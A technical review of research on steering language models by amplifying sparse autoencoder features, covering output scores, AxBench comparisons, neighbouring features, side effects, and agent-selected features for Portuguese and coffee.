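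Steering alone was no improvement on the main tests. The table shows two of these tests, with masked images used for the input-based labels. The overlap score compares the region where the feature is active with the region that a segmentation model marks when given the label, where 1 is a perfect match. For the ranking score, an image generator draws pictures from the label. The score is the chance that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, and guessing gives 0.5.

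| Model | Source of the label | Overlap | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Steering a blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| | Top five images | 0.211 | 0.723 |
| | Top five images, with steering | 0.216 | 0.788 |
| InternVL3-14B | Steering a blank image | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| | Top five images | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| | Top five images, with steering | 0.228 | 0.823 |

Labels from steering roughly matched those from the top images on overlap but were clearly worse on ranking. Steering with random directions of the same length did much worse, so the labels depend on the feature. The steering labels also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, which suggests that part of the shortfall comes from the model's limited ability to describe what it receives.

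The best labels came from combining the two methods, adding the feature's direction while the model processed the top five images. As with the ensembles of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Input-based labels also tended to score better the more closely they resembled the steering label for the same feature, so steering, which takes little compute, can help identify which labels to trust.

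All of these scores measure how well a label describes the images that activate the feature. Ferrando and colleagues used an intervention to write the labels but did not test whether the labels predict the effects of further interventions, so their results can't show how often a visual feature responds to one thing but changes the language model's output to describe another. Steering a blank image would also be a poor way to find suppression, for the same reason that amplifying a suppressing unit on a neutral prompt is.

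## A feature that detects "primary" and a feature that produces "hair"

To steer a model towards a topic, people usually search the labels of the thousands of features in an SAE and choose one to amplify. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often leads to the wrong feature, because many features that respond to a topic don't make the model write about it. They illustrate the problem with two features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B.

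Feature 9508 in layer 8 is most active on the word "primary", and the top five tokens in its vocabulary projection are all forms of that word. Feature 8827 in layer 22 has forms of "hair" at the top of its projection, but the tokens that activate it most do not appear there. Arad and colleagues amplified each feature by different amounts while the model continued the prompt "She saw a".

| Amplification | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
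|---|---|---|
| Low | A woman in the distance, dressed in black | The same text |
| Intermediate | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl in the crowd with messy hair |
| High | "School" again and again, with an occasional "primary" | "Hair" again and again |

For the "primary" feature, the top-activating inputs and the vocabulary projection agree, but neither predicts what the model writes. Amplifying the feature probably makes the residual stream resemble its state just after the model has read "primary", so the 17 layers after layer 8 predict the word that usually follows, "school". The "hair" feature is in layer 22, and the three layers after it have less opportunity to transform what it adds.

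(Arad and colleagues class the text about the teacher as showing no steering effect. It might be a weak version of "school", but one sentence is too little to tell.)

### The input score and the output score

To sort features into these two kinds, Arad and colleagues compute two scores. Both use a list ℓ of the 20 tokens at the top of the feature's vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on the list:

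S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

Here T contains the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 texts on Neuronpedia. For example, if 37 of 45 such tokens are on the list, the score is 0.82. The "primary" feature scores 0.82, and the "hair" feature scores 0.

The output score measures how far amplifying the feature raises the listed tokens. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next one. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

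P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal)

For the amplified run, they find the largest activation of any feature at that position and add ten times that amount to the tested feature's activation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and that " hair" is the highest-ranked token on the list in both runs.

| Run | Rank of " hair" | Probability | P |
|---|---|---|---|
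| Normal | 4,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0000098 |
| Amplified | 2 | 0.30 | 0.2999977 |

The output score is 0.2999977 − 0.0000098, or about 0.30. The real "hair" feature scores 0.808, and the "primary" feature scores 0.000005.

The rank hardly matters in this formula. A token at rank r can have a probability of at most 1/r, because every token above it is at least as likely, so the rank term never subtracts more than 1/|V|, which is about 0.000004 here. On a neutral prompt, the output score is in effect the probability that the amplified model gives to the most likely token on the list. A feature that raised all 20 listed tokens to 4 percent each would make the model write one of them 80 percent of the time, but would score only 0.04.

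### High input scores early, high output scores late

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 randomly chosen features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 features in all, and found that few score high on both. Features in the first half of each model tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reverses in the last third, which fits the earlier finding that prediction neurons become common from about the middle of a model.

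Both scores are low in the middle layers, and Arad and colleagues suggest that features there have intermediate roles. But both scores depend on the same list of 20 tokens, so a feature also scores low on both if vocabulary projection fails to describe it.

The researchers anticipated the objection that vocabulary projection often gives unreadable lists in early layers, and pointed to features with sensible lists even in layers 0 and 1. One layer 1 feature is active on "cleared" and "clearing", and its list includes "cleared", "clearance" and "cleaned". But such a list may only restate what activates the feature, and the low output scores suggest that it usually does.

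### Steering before and after filtering

If the output score works, discarding features with low scores should improve steering. To test this, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 neutral openings, such as "Studies indicate that", by up to 20 tokens. They measured success as the average number of listed tokens in each text. For each feature, they excluded amplification settings that produced more than three listed tokens per text, then chose the remaining setting with the best ratio of success to perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is.

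Without filtering, the texts contained about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. Removing the roughly 60 percent of features with an output score below 0.01 increased the average by about 0.4, and raising the threshold to 0.9 brought it to 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

Part of this gain comes from using later layers. Among features from roughly the last 40 percent of each model, success was already about 0.8 without a filter. The strictest threshold again raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, so filtering by the score helps even when only later layers are used.

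The test is also partly circular. The output score measures whether amplifying a feature makes a token from its list likely after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The success measure counts tokens from the same list in texts generated from 50 neutral openings, including that prompt. The result shows that a single forward pass predicts this count over 20 tokens, which is useful because it takes much less compute than generating the texts. But it can't show that the texts are about what the feature's label describes.

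### Results on AxBench

A less circular test uses AxBench, a steering benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). It pairs SAE features with their labels and amplifies each feature while the model follows an unrelated instruction. A judge model then gives the text separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the labelled concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so it is zero if any mark is zero.

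*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of how this works. When an "alcohol" feature was amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave 1.5 overall. When a "China" feature was amplified, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, which gave 0 overall.

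Arad and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of features and concepts from two layers of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their results with those Wu and colleagues reported for other methods.

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains an edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
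| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Amplifies the feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Amplifies the feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
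| | Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| | Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The SAE-A row shows that choosing the feature that best detects a concept gave no better steering than choosing by label.

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered scores with the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues reported. The filtered scores were 2.9 times as high in layer 20 and 3.4 times as high in layer 31. But Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were already much higher than Wu and colleagues' scores. Filtering raised those unfiltered scores by 86 percent in layer 20 and 21 percent in layer 31.

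They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they used different instructions or because the judge model is unstable. The order of averaging may also have contributed. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, AxBench combines the three marks for each text and then averages over texts. Arad and colleagues average each mark over five texts and then combine the averages, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one text gets 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, another gets 0 and 2, and both get 2 for fluency. Neither text does everything asked, and AxBench would give both 0. Averaging first gives marks of 1, 1 and 2, which combine to a score of 1.2.

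The table's comparison with other methods is therefore looser than it looks. Arad and colleagues also used a different judge, and their average leaves out concepts whose features fail the filter, while the averages for the other methods include every concept. The published version's abstract describes the filtered features as matching existing supervised methods. In layer 31 they beat ReFT-r1 and DiffMean, but they score about a fifth lower than LoRA and less than half as high as prompting. The fairest comparison is between the filtered and unfiltered runs.

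### Features that produce the companions of their top word

Some features have high input and output scores. Feature 6820 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it makes the model write "lenses". Similarly, a feature for "long" produces "term", one for "have" produces "been", and one for "missions" produces "statement".

These features get high output scores because the companion word is also on the list, below the forms of the top word. Otherwise they behave like the "primary" feature, and the difference in score may be due to the list's cutoff at 20 tokens. "School" was apparently not on the "primary" feature's list, since no listed token became likely when the researchers amplified that feature. If "school" had been on the list, the feature could have had a high output score too.

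To check that this pattern is general, Arad and colleagues compared each feature's top listed token with the tokens the model wrote, using pointwise mutual information. This is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, so it is negative for words that occur together less often than chance. Features with high input scores had much higher values, whatever their output scores. Features with a high output score but a low input score had negative values on average, probably because they produce the top word itself, and words rarely appear twice in a row.

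Arad and colleagues conclude that features high on both scores may be worse for steering. Someone who wants text about contacts would get "lenses". The output score doesn't show which listed word it is based on, so a user could also catch this problem by reading the steered text.

### What the output score misses

The output score tests whether the vocabulary projection predicts the effect of amplification. It doesn't use the feature's label, so a feature labelled "competition" that strongly promotes "war" would pass the filter. Filtering improves AxBench scores only to the extent that features with strong effects on their listed words also tend to have fitting labels.

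The score also cannot identify suppressing features. This inference comes from the formula, and Arad and colleagues did not test it. The list contains only words from the top of the projection, while the words that a suppressing feature lowers are at the bottom. Using those words instead would hardly help, because they are usually already unlikely after a neutral prompt, so the score would stay close to zero. A suppressing feature could score well only if strong amplification raised the unrelated words at the top of its list. The filter would therefore normally discard the feature, even if its label was accurate and someone wanted to use it to keep a word out of the text.

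### Later tests of the filter

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on SAEs they had trained themselves, using AxBench's scoring method. They also proposed an alternative that doesn't need a word list. They measure how much amplifying a feature changes the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens, and prefer features that cause a large change in either direction.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
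|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The output score helped in every model, and the change in confidence helped more. Wang and colleagues report that their method beat the output score by an average of 52.52 percent, but the scores in the table give 41, 37 and 13 percent. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which favours their method.

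Liu and colleagues, whose agent DAFI describes a feature's inputs and outputs separately, found no such benefit in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. On 500 AxBench pairs, selecting features with a judge model that used DAFI's descriptions worked 23.2 percent better than no filter and 30.5 percent better than the output score, averaged over different numbers of retained features. These figures imply that the output score did about 6 percent worse than no filter. In this smaller model, features with high output scores often produced text that was not fluent or didn't follow the instruction.

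Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the result in Gemma-2-9B, because they used a different model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing how much to amplify. Their result is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' gain in the same 2B model, although Wang and colleagues worked in layer 12 with different SAEs and concepts. DAFI's selection has an advantage because the judge can compare the concept with evidence of what each feature does to the output.

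Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more favourable to choosing features by their inputs. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag this share best predicted. They then discarded features with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches. In two layers of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA on several forums, though not as well as prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

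These features therefore mostly did what their activations suggested, which seems to conflict with the poor result for SAE-A. One reason may be that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, while SAE-A had to supply a feature for every concept. Their tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting also scored higher with the simpler tags. But simpler labels can't fully explain the difference, because the selected features beat random ones even when both groups had their original Neuronpedia labels. The pipeline did not produce good steering in Llama-3.1-8B.

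### Predicting steering from neighbouring features

Two features with similar decoder rows add similar vectors to the residual stream, even if they are active on different texts. Choosing features by their activations can therefore miss some that would steer well. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with many features at once and rank the features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted text. Some low-ranked features pointed in nearly the same direction as high-ranked ones. A likely cause is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features.

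Replacing some of the selected features with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four ranking methods. Each neighbour's weight was based on its similarity. The gains were mostly small, with a median of about 1.2 percentage points and a maximum of 4.5.

The neighbours may also help predict how strongly someone has to amplify a feature. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, selected features that were more active on unsafe requests than on neutral text and changed the model's output when amplified. For each feature, they found the smallest amplification that raised the share of refusals by ten percentage points. They compared that amplification with the feature's neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between its decoder row and the 50 most similar rows.

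Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed less amplification (rank correlation −0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.288 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B). The proposed explanation is that amplifying a feature also pushes the residual stream along similar directions, so less amplification is enough when the neighbours also promote refusals. For example, if two decoder rows have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one moves the stream 2 units along the other. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But Khan and colleagues defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they had selected, so some of this alignment may come from the definition.

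Neighbour density can rank features but can't predict how much to amplify each one, since it explained almost none of the variation in the actual amounts. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and absent in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where steering ruined much of the text. In Qwen3-8B it was close to zero among features that reached the target, and features that never reached the target tended to be in dense neighbourhoods. Khan and colleagues tested only refusals and only amplification, and did not measure side effects.

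In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured two kinds of side effect for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the change in the logits on one text and the average change over all texts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that shift noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. Duan trained a simple regression to predict both from properties such as neighbour density and how often a feature is active, then used it to pick one group of features predicted to steer cleanly and another predicted not to. The table shows how the two groups did on new texts.

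| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions worked for both measures in GPT-2, for stability in Pythia and for collateral in Llama. In Gemma-2-2B, they gave only a slight reduction in collateral. The most useful property differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

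In GPT-2, features in more crowded neighbourhoods disturbed more features in the later layer, with a correlation of 0.466. The crowding that made refusal features easier to steer in Gemma may therefore come with more side effects, but nobody has shown both effects in the same model.

The stability figures for Gemma and Llama agree with Hoang and colleagues' finding that few features have one consistent effect on the logits. At a stability of around 0.2, the change on any one text has little in common with the average change. Duan added only one unit of each feature's direction, and adding more might have had more consistent effects.

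## Features that respond to Portuguese but do not produce it, and how far steering can be trusted

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave ten AI agents a concept and a large SAE, and had each submit the one feature that best represented the concept. When the concept was Portuguese, seven of the ten submitted features that were active on some Portuguese sentences but did not make the model write Portuguese on any of 20 prompts. The agents had only activations to go by, so the task shows how well input evidence alone can identify a feature for steering. The result also depends on the steering test, which can fail for several reasons.

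### What the agents could measure

The benchmark has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, from cats to tax filing, in two layers of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Each layer's SAE has 131,072 features. An agent could write up to 64 texts at a time and get back either the most active features on each text or the activations of features it named. It had no internet access, so it could not look up labels on Neuronpedia, and it had no tool for steering.

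Kimi K3 used this tool well, writing a Portuguese passage about a trip to the market, English and Spanish translations of it, and an English text about Portugal. Feature 41424 had an activation of 26.33 on the Portuguese passage, 1.80 on the Spanish one and zero on both English texts. Kimi K3 submitted this feature, which Tan and colleagues had also chosen as their expert reference. Claude Opus 5 made the same kind of comparison for feature 114418 and submitted it even though it was more active on the English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81).

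Input evidence could also count against a feature that works. Feature 41424 was more active on an English passage that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about the Portuguese language (33.67) than on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings (20.96). Claude Opus 4.8 found an activation of 45.58 on a French text about Brazil and only 10.02 on a Portuguese text about a neighbour's car. From these texts alone, a fair label would be "Portugal, Brazil and their language". Both agents submitted other features, which were inactive on the English and French texts.

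A label based on a few texts can be completely wrong. In the "cat" task, Claude Opus 5 rejected feature 19127 because it was active on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and Tan and colleagues describe it as detecting the letters "cat". But Kimi K3 measured activations of 35 and 40 for the same feature in the same layer on its English and Spanish market texts, which don't contain those letters, so the feature is probably active on a lot of text.

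### Scoring the Portuguese features

Tan and colleagues tested each submitted feature on eight Portuguese sentences and twelve controls that the agents had not seen. Four controls were unrelated, and eight were easy to confuse with Portuguese, such as a Spanish sentence or an English one about Portuguese grammar. A feature's activation on a sentence was the average of its three highest token activations. They computed three scores:

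Activation = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

Rank = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_feature + r_expert)

Steering = 100 × (T_feature − the larger of T_normal and T_random) / 4

AUROC is the chance that a random Portuguese sentence activates the feature more than a random control does. In the rank score, r is the feature's average position among all 131,072 features on the Portuguese sentences, where 1 is the most active. T is a judge model's average rating, from 0 to 4, of the extent to which answers were in coherent Portuguese. The judge rated answers written with the feature amplified, without steering, and with a random direction of the same length. Answers written with the expert feature amplified averaged 3.4 and the other two sets averaged zero, so the feature's steering score was 85. Negative activation and steering scores count as zero.

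Each agent ran every task three times. The table shows the Portuguese features from one of these runs. The activation scores marked "about" follow from the published activations.

| Feature | Submitted by | Activation score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 | Kimi K3 (also the expert feature) | 100 | 85.0 |
| 49607 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 88.8 |
| 27283 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| 68458 | Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | about 46 | 0 |
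| 114418 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 0 |
| 84579 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 40 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that many features separated Portuguese well but few could steer. In their figures for this task, the three features that steered were also the three that separated Portuguese best, so the result seems less surprising. Feature 68458 was inactive on a Portuguese sentence about children playing in the rain, and it was more active on an English sentence about a warranty than on five of the eight Portuguese sentences.

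A feature's activation strength was a much worse guide. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature had the highest steering score, but its average activation on the Portuguese sentences was only 5.3, compared with 18.5 for the expert feature, and its rank score was 4. Feature 114418 had a similar average activation, 5.7, but produced no Portuguese.

### Other concepts

The gap between detecting and producing is clearer across all 20 tasks, where the expert features averaged 98.9 for activation but only 57.8 for steering. Among the agents, the best averages were 92.9 for activation (Kimi K3) and 31.5 for steering (Grok 4.6). The expert features' activation score is high partly because Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts to select most of those features, but this does not explain their moderate steering score as easily.

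Most agents scored zero for steering in Spanish, as they did in Portuguese. In the real-estate task, the expert feature separated property listings perfectly but had a steering score of only 39. A feature that several agents preferred separated them slightly less well (AUROC 0.917) but scored 90. However, 32.5 percent of the answers it steered were broken or severely repetitive, which the steering score does not penalize.

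In 27 of its 60 searches, Claude Opus 5 measured the expert feature's activations and then submitted a different feature. This wasn't always a mistake, as the real-estate task shows, but it suggests that activations are often not enough to tell which of several plausible features will steer the output. An agent that could also amplify its candidate features might do much better, but the benchmark did not allow this.

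### Coffee, coffins and the choice of strength

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested whether successful steering examples hold up when the feature, layer, strength or prompt changes. They used Llama-3.1-8B with public SAEs for all 32 layers, and began by replicating results Anthropic published for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The basic results held. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more related to coffee. Amplifying it with a coefficient of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, a passage about a Swedish breakfast no longer mentioned coffee.

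A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" actually responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature at −20 it wrote "casket". Amplifying the feature after "My favorite drink is" produces fluent text about coffee, so the most obvious steering test would have confirmed the wrong label.

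Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, have the same label. The table shows how the model continued "My favorite drink is" with each of the three features.

| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A margarita, then coffee drinks | A margarita | A margarita |
| 5 | "Coffee" again and again | Fluent text about coffee | A margarita |
| 10 | A string of coffee words | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
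| 20 | Broken text | A cup "of black", with cream | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Gibberish | "Shop", "grounds", "beans", "break" | Fluent text about coffee |
| 50 | Gibberish | The same kind of word list | Breaks down after "I love coffee" |

A test with a steering coefficient of 5 would have supported the label only in layer 19, and a test with 30 only in layer 29. Ronge and colleagues found that steering generally worked best in the middle layers and had little effect in later ones, but the layer 29 feature worked well over a wide range once the coefficient was high enough. They also noticed that coffee features have larger activations in later layers, so the same coefficient may be a smaller change relative to those activations. At 30, the layer 19 feature behaves like the "contact" feature that produces "lenses", since "shop", "grounds" and "break" often follow "coffee".

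Context also affects whether a feature activates. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". When the feature was amplified at 5, the favourite drink in the output was a glass of cold water, and at 10 it was a glass of wine.

Some results changed direction as the steering strength rose. A tennis feature changed the favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at strength 6. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because Ronge and colleagues show only one sampled text per setting, and a tiny change in probabilities can change the rest of a sampled text. Even without steering, their published continuations about the margarita differ after the first sentence. They also chose their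 examples as warnings and don't estimate how common such failures are.

### How often steering matches the label

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured how often steering succeeded for random features. They trained SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and sampled 300 features from each. A language model wrote input-based labels, and they then amplified each labelled feature at strength 5 on three prompts. A judge model compared the steered and unsteered texts on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant no difference in how the texts related to the label, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

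With an ordinary SAE, 57 of 900 tests succeeded, or 6.3 percent. They then trained an SAE with weight regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

The decoder directions were already fixed at length 1, so the penalty shrank only the encoder weights. The success rate rose to 13.0 percent, or 72 of 555 tests. There were fewer tests because 115 of the 300 sampled features got no valid label. If the missing tests count as failures, the rate is 8.0 percent, not much better than without the penalty.

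Jedryszek and Crook think the penalty helps mainly by removing weak or redundant features. The SAE trained with it kept 1,699 usable features out of 16,384, and their directions overlapped about as much as those in the ordinary SAE. They didn't compare this SAE with a smaller one trained without the penalty, which might do equally well. At these rates, the ordinary SAE would still contain several times as many features whose steering effects match their labels, though many could be near-duplicates.

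The penalty also made a label's input-based score a slightly better predictor of steering success, but the rank correlation was still low, rising from 0.060 to 0.144. Most of the features with the best-scoring labels would still fail this test.

Even with a success rate of 6 or 13 percent, the other labels may still be right. One steering strength can't suit every feature, and three prompts are few. The scoring also counts a text that moves away from the labelled concept as a failure, although a feature that suppresses the concept would produce such a text. Jedryszek and Crook don't report how often the judge would pass a label taken from a different feature, so some of the successes may be due to chance.

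### Finding out why a steering test failed

Steering strength is the easiest explanation to check. The test can be repeated at several strengths in both directions, and if the labelled concept appears in coherent text at any of them, the original strength was the problem. Coherence has to be checked separately. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors, which look for repeated words and very short answers, flagged no broken text in settings where vocabulary variety had fallen to about a third of normal.

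Steering at a range of strengths can also reveal a second effect that the label doesn't mention, as with the Qwen disclaimer feature. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a steering strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 percent and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6 to 100 percent, while the text stayed as varied as normal.

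Weak steering is unlikely to explain why feature 68458 did not produce Portuguese. Tan and colleagues tried five strengths from 80 to 240 on separate prompts, kept those that gave coherent text, and chose the one that produced the most Portuguese, taking the lowest if there was a tie. They ended up with 80 for this feature, which is what this method would select if no strength had worked. The remaining possibility is that a higher strength would have produced Portuguese but made the text incoherent.

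**A wrong label** fails on new texts where it and its nearest alternatives predict different activations. For the "coff" feature, "espresso" and "coffin" are enough to tell the labels apart. Steering can also test a label if the two labels predict different results on the chosen prompt, as they do on the funeral sentence. The three failed Portuguese features did badly on new texts before anyone steered with them, so a wrong label is the best explanation for their failure.

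**A feature that only detects** passes those tests, but removing it from texts where it is active changes the next-word probabilities no more than removing other, equally active features. If the probabilities change more than that, the feature has an effect the steering test missed. It may promote a word other than the one in its label, as the "primary" feature does with "school". Listing the logits that rise will show this.

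The effect may also depend on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues built a task in which the model must find trigger words in a prompt and give the arbitrary word that earlier examples paired with them. They found nine features in one SAE that were active in nearly every such prompt. Removing all nine cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other features with similar activations left it at 93.6 percent on average. Amplifying such a feature after "I think" would be a poor way to discover what it does, because its effects vary so much between prompts.

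**A concept spread over several features** calls for steering with them together, with the same total push as for a single feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three Qwen features related to philosophy and the mind at 500 each, which put words such as "consciousness" into 32 of 36 answers about soup, engines and tyres. Amplifying only the main feature at 500 put such words into none of 45 answers. But the combined push from the three features is almost twice as large, and amplifying the main feature alone at 1,000 put them into 25 of 45. Much of the apparent benefit of combining features therefore came from pushing harder. The text was very repetitive both with the three features and with the single feature at 1,000.

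Suppression gave a clearer result. Suppressing all three features at a strength of 500 produced the placeholder text mentioned earlier, but suppressing any one alone at that strength left the recipes normal. To check whether these particular features mattered, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed five other sets of three, matched for the size of the push. None of the resulting 360 texts contained such placeholders, though many were damaged in other ways.

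A unit that suppresses certain words should be tested by removing it, instead of amplifying it, on texts where those words are likely. Nobody has reported doing this for the features that respond to Portuguese but do not produce it. It would mean giving the model a Portuguese text to continue and checking whether Portuguese words become more likely without the feature.

Steering with the failed features left the model's answers in English but removed small pieces of the text, as in "developed by Gemma team" and "website' server". Perhaps these features lower the logits of common English tokens such as "the" and the "s" after an apostrophe. Tan and colleagues don't print the answers written with random directions, so any push of that size might cause the same damage. Comparing the logits lowered by each feature with those lowered by random directions would distinguish the two explanations.
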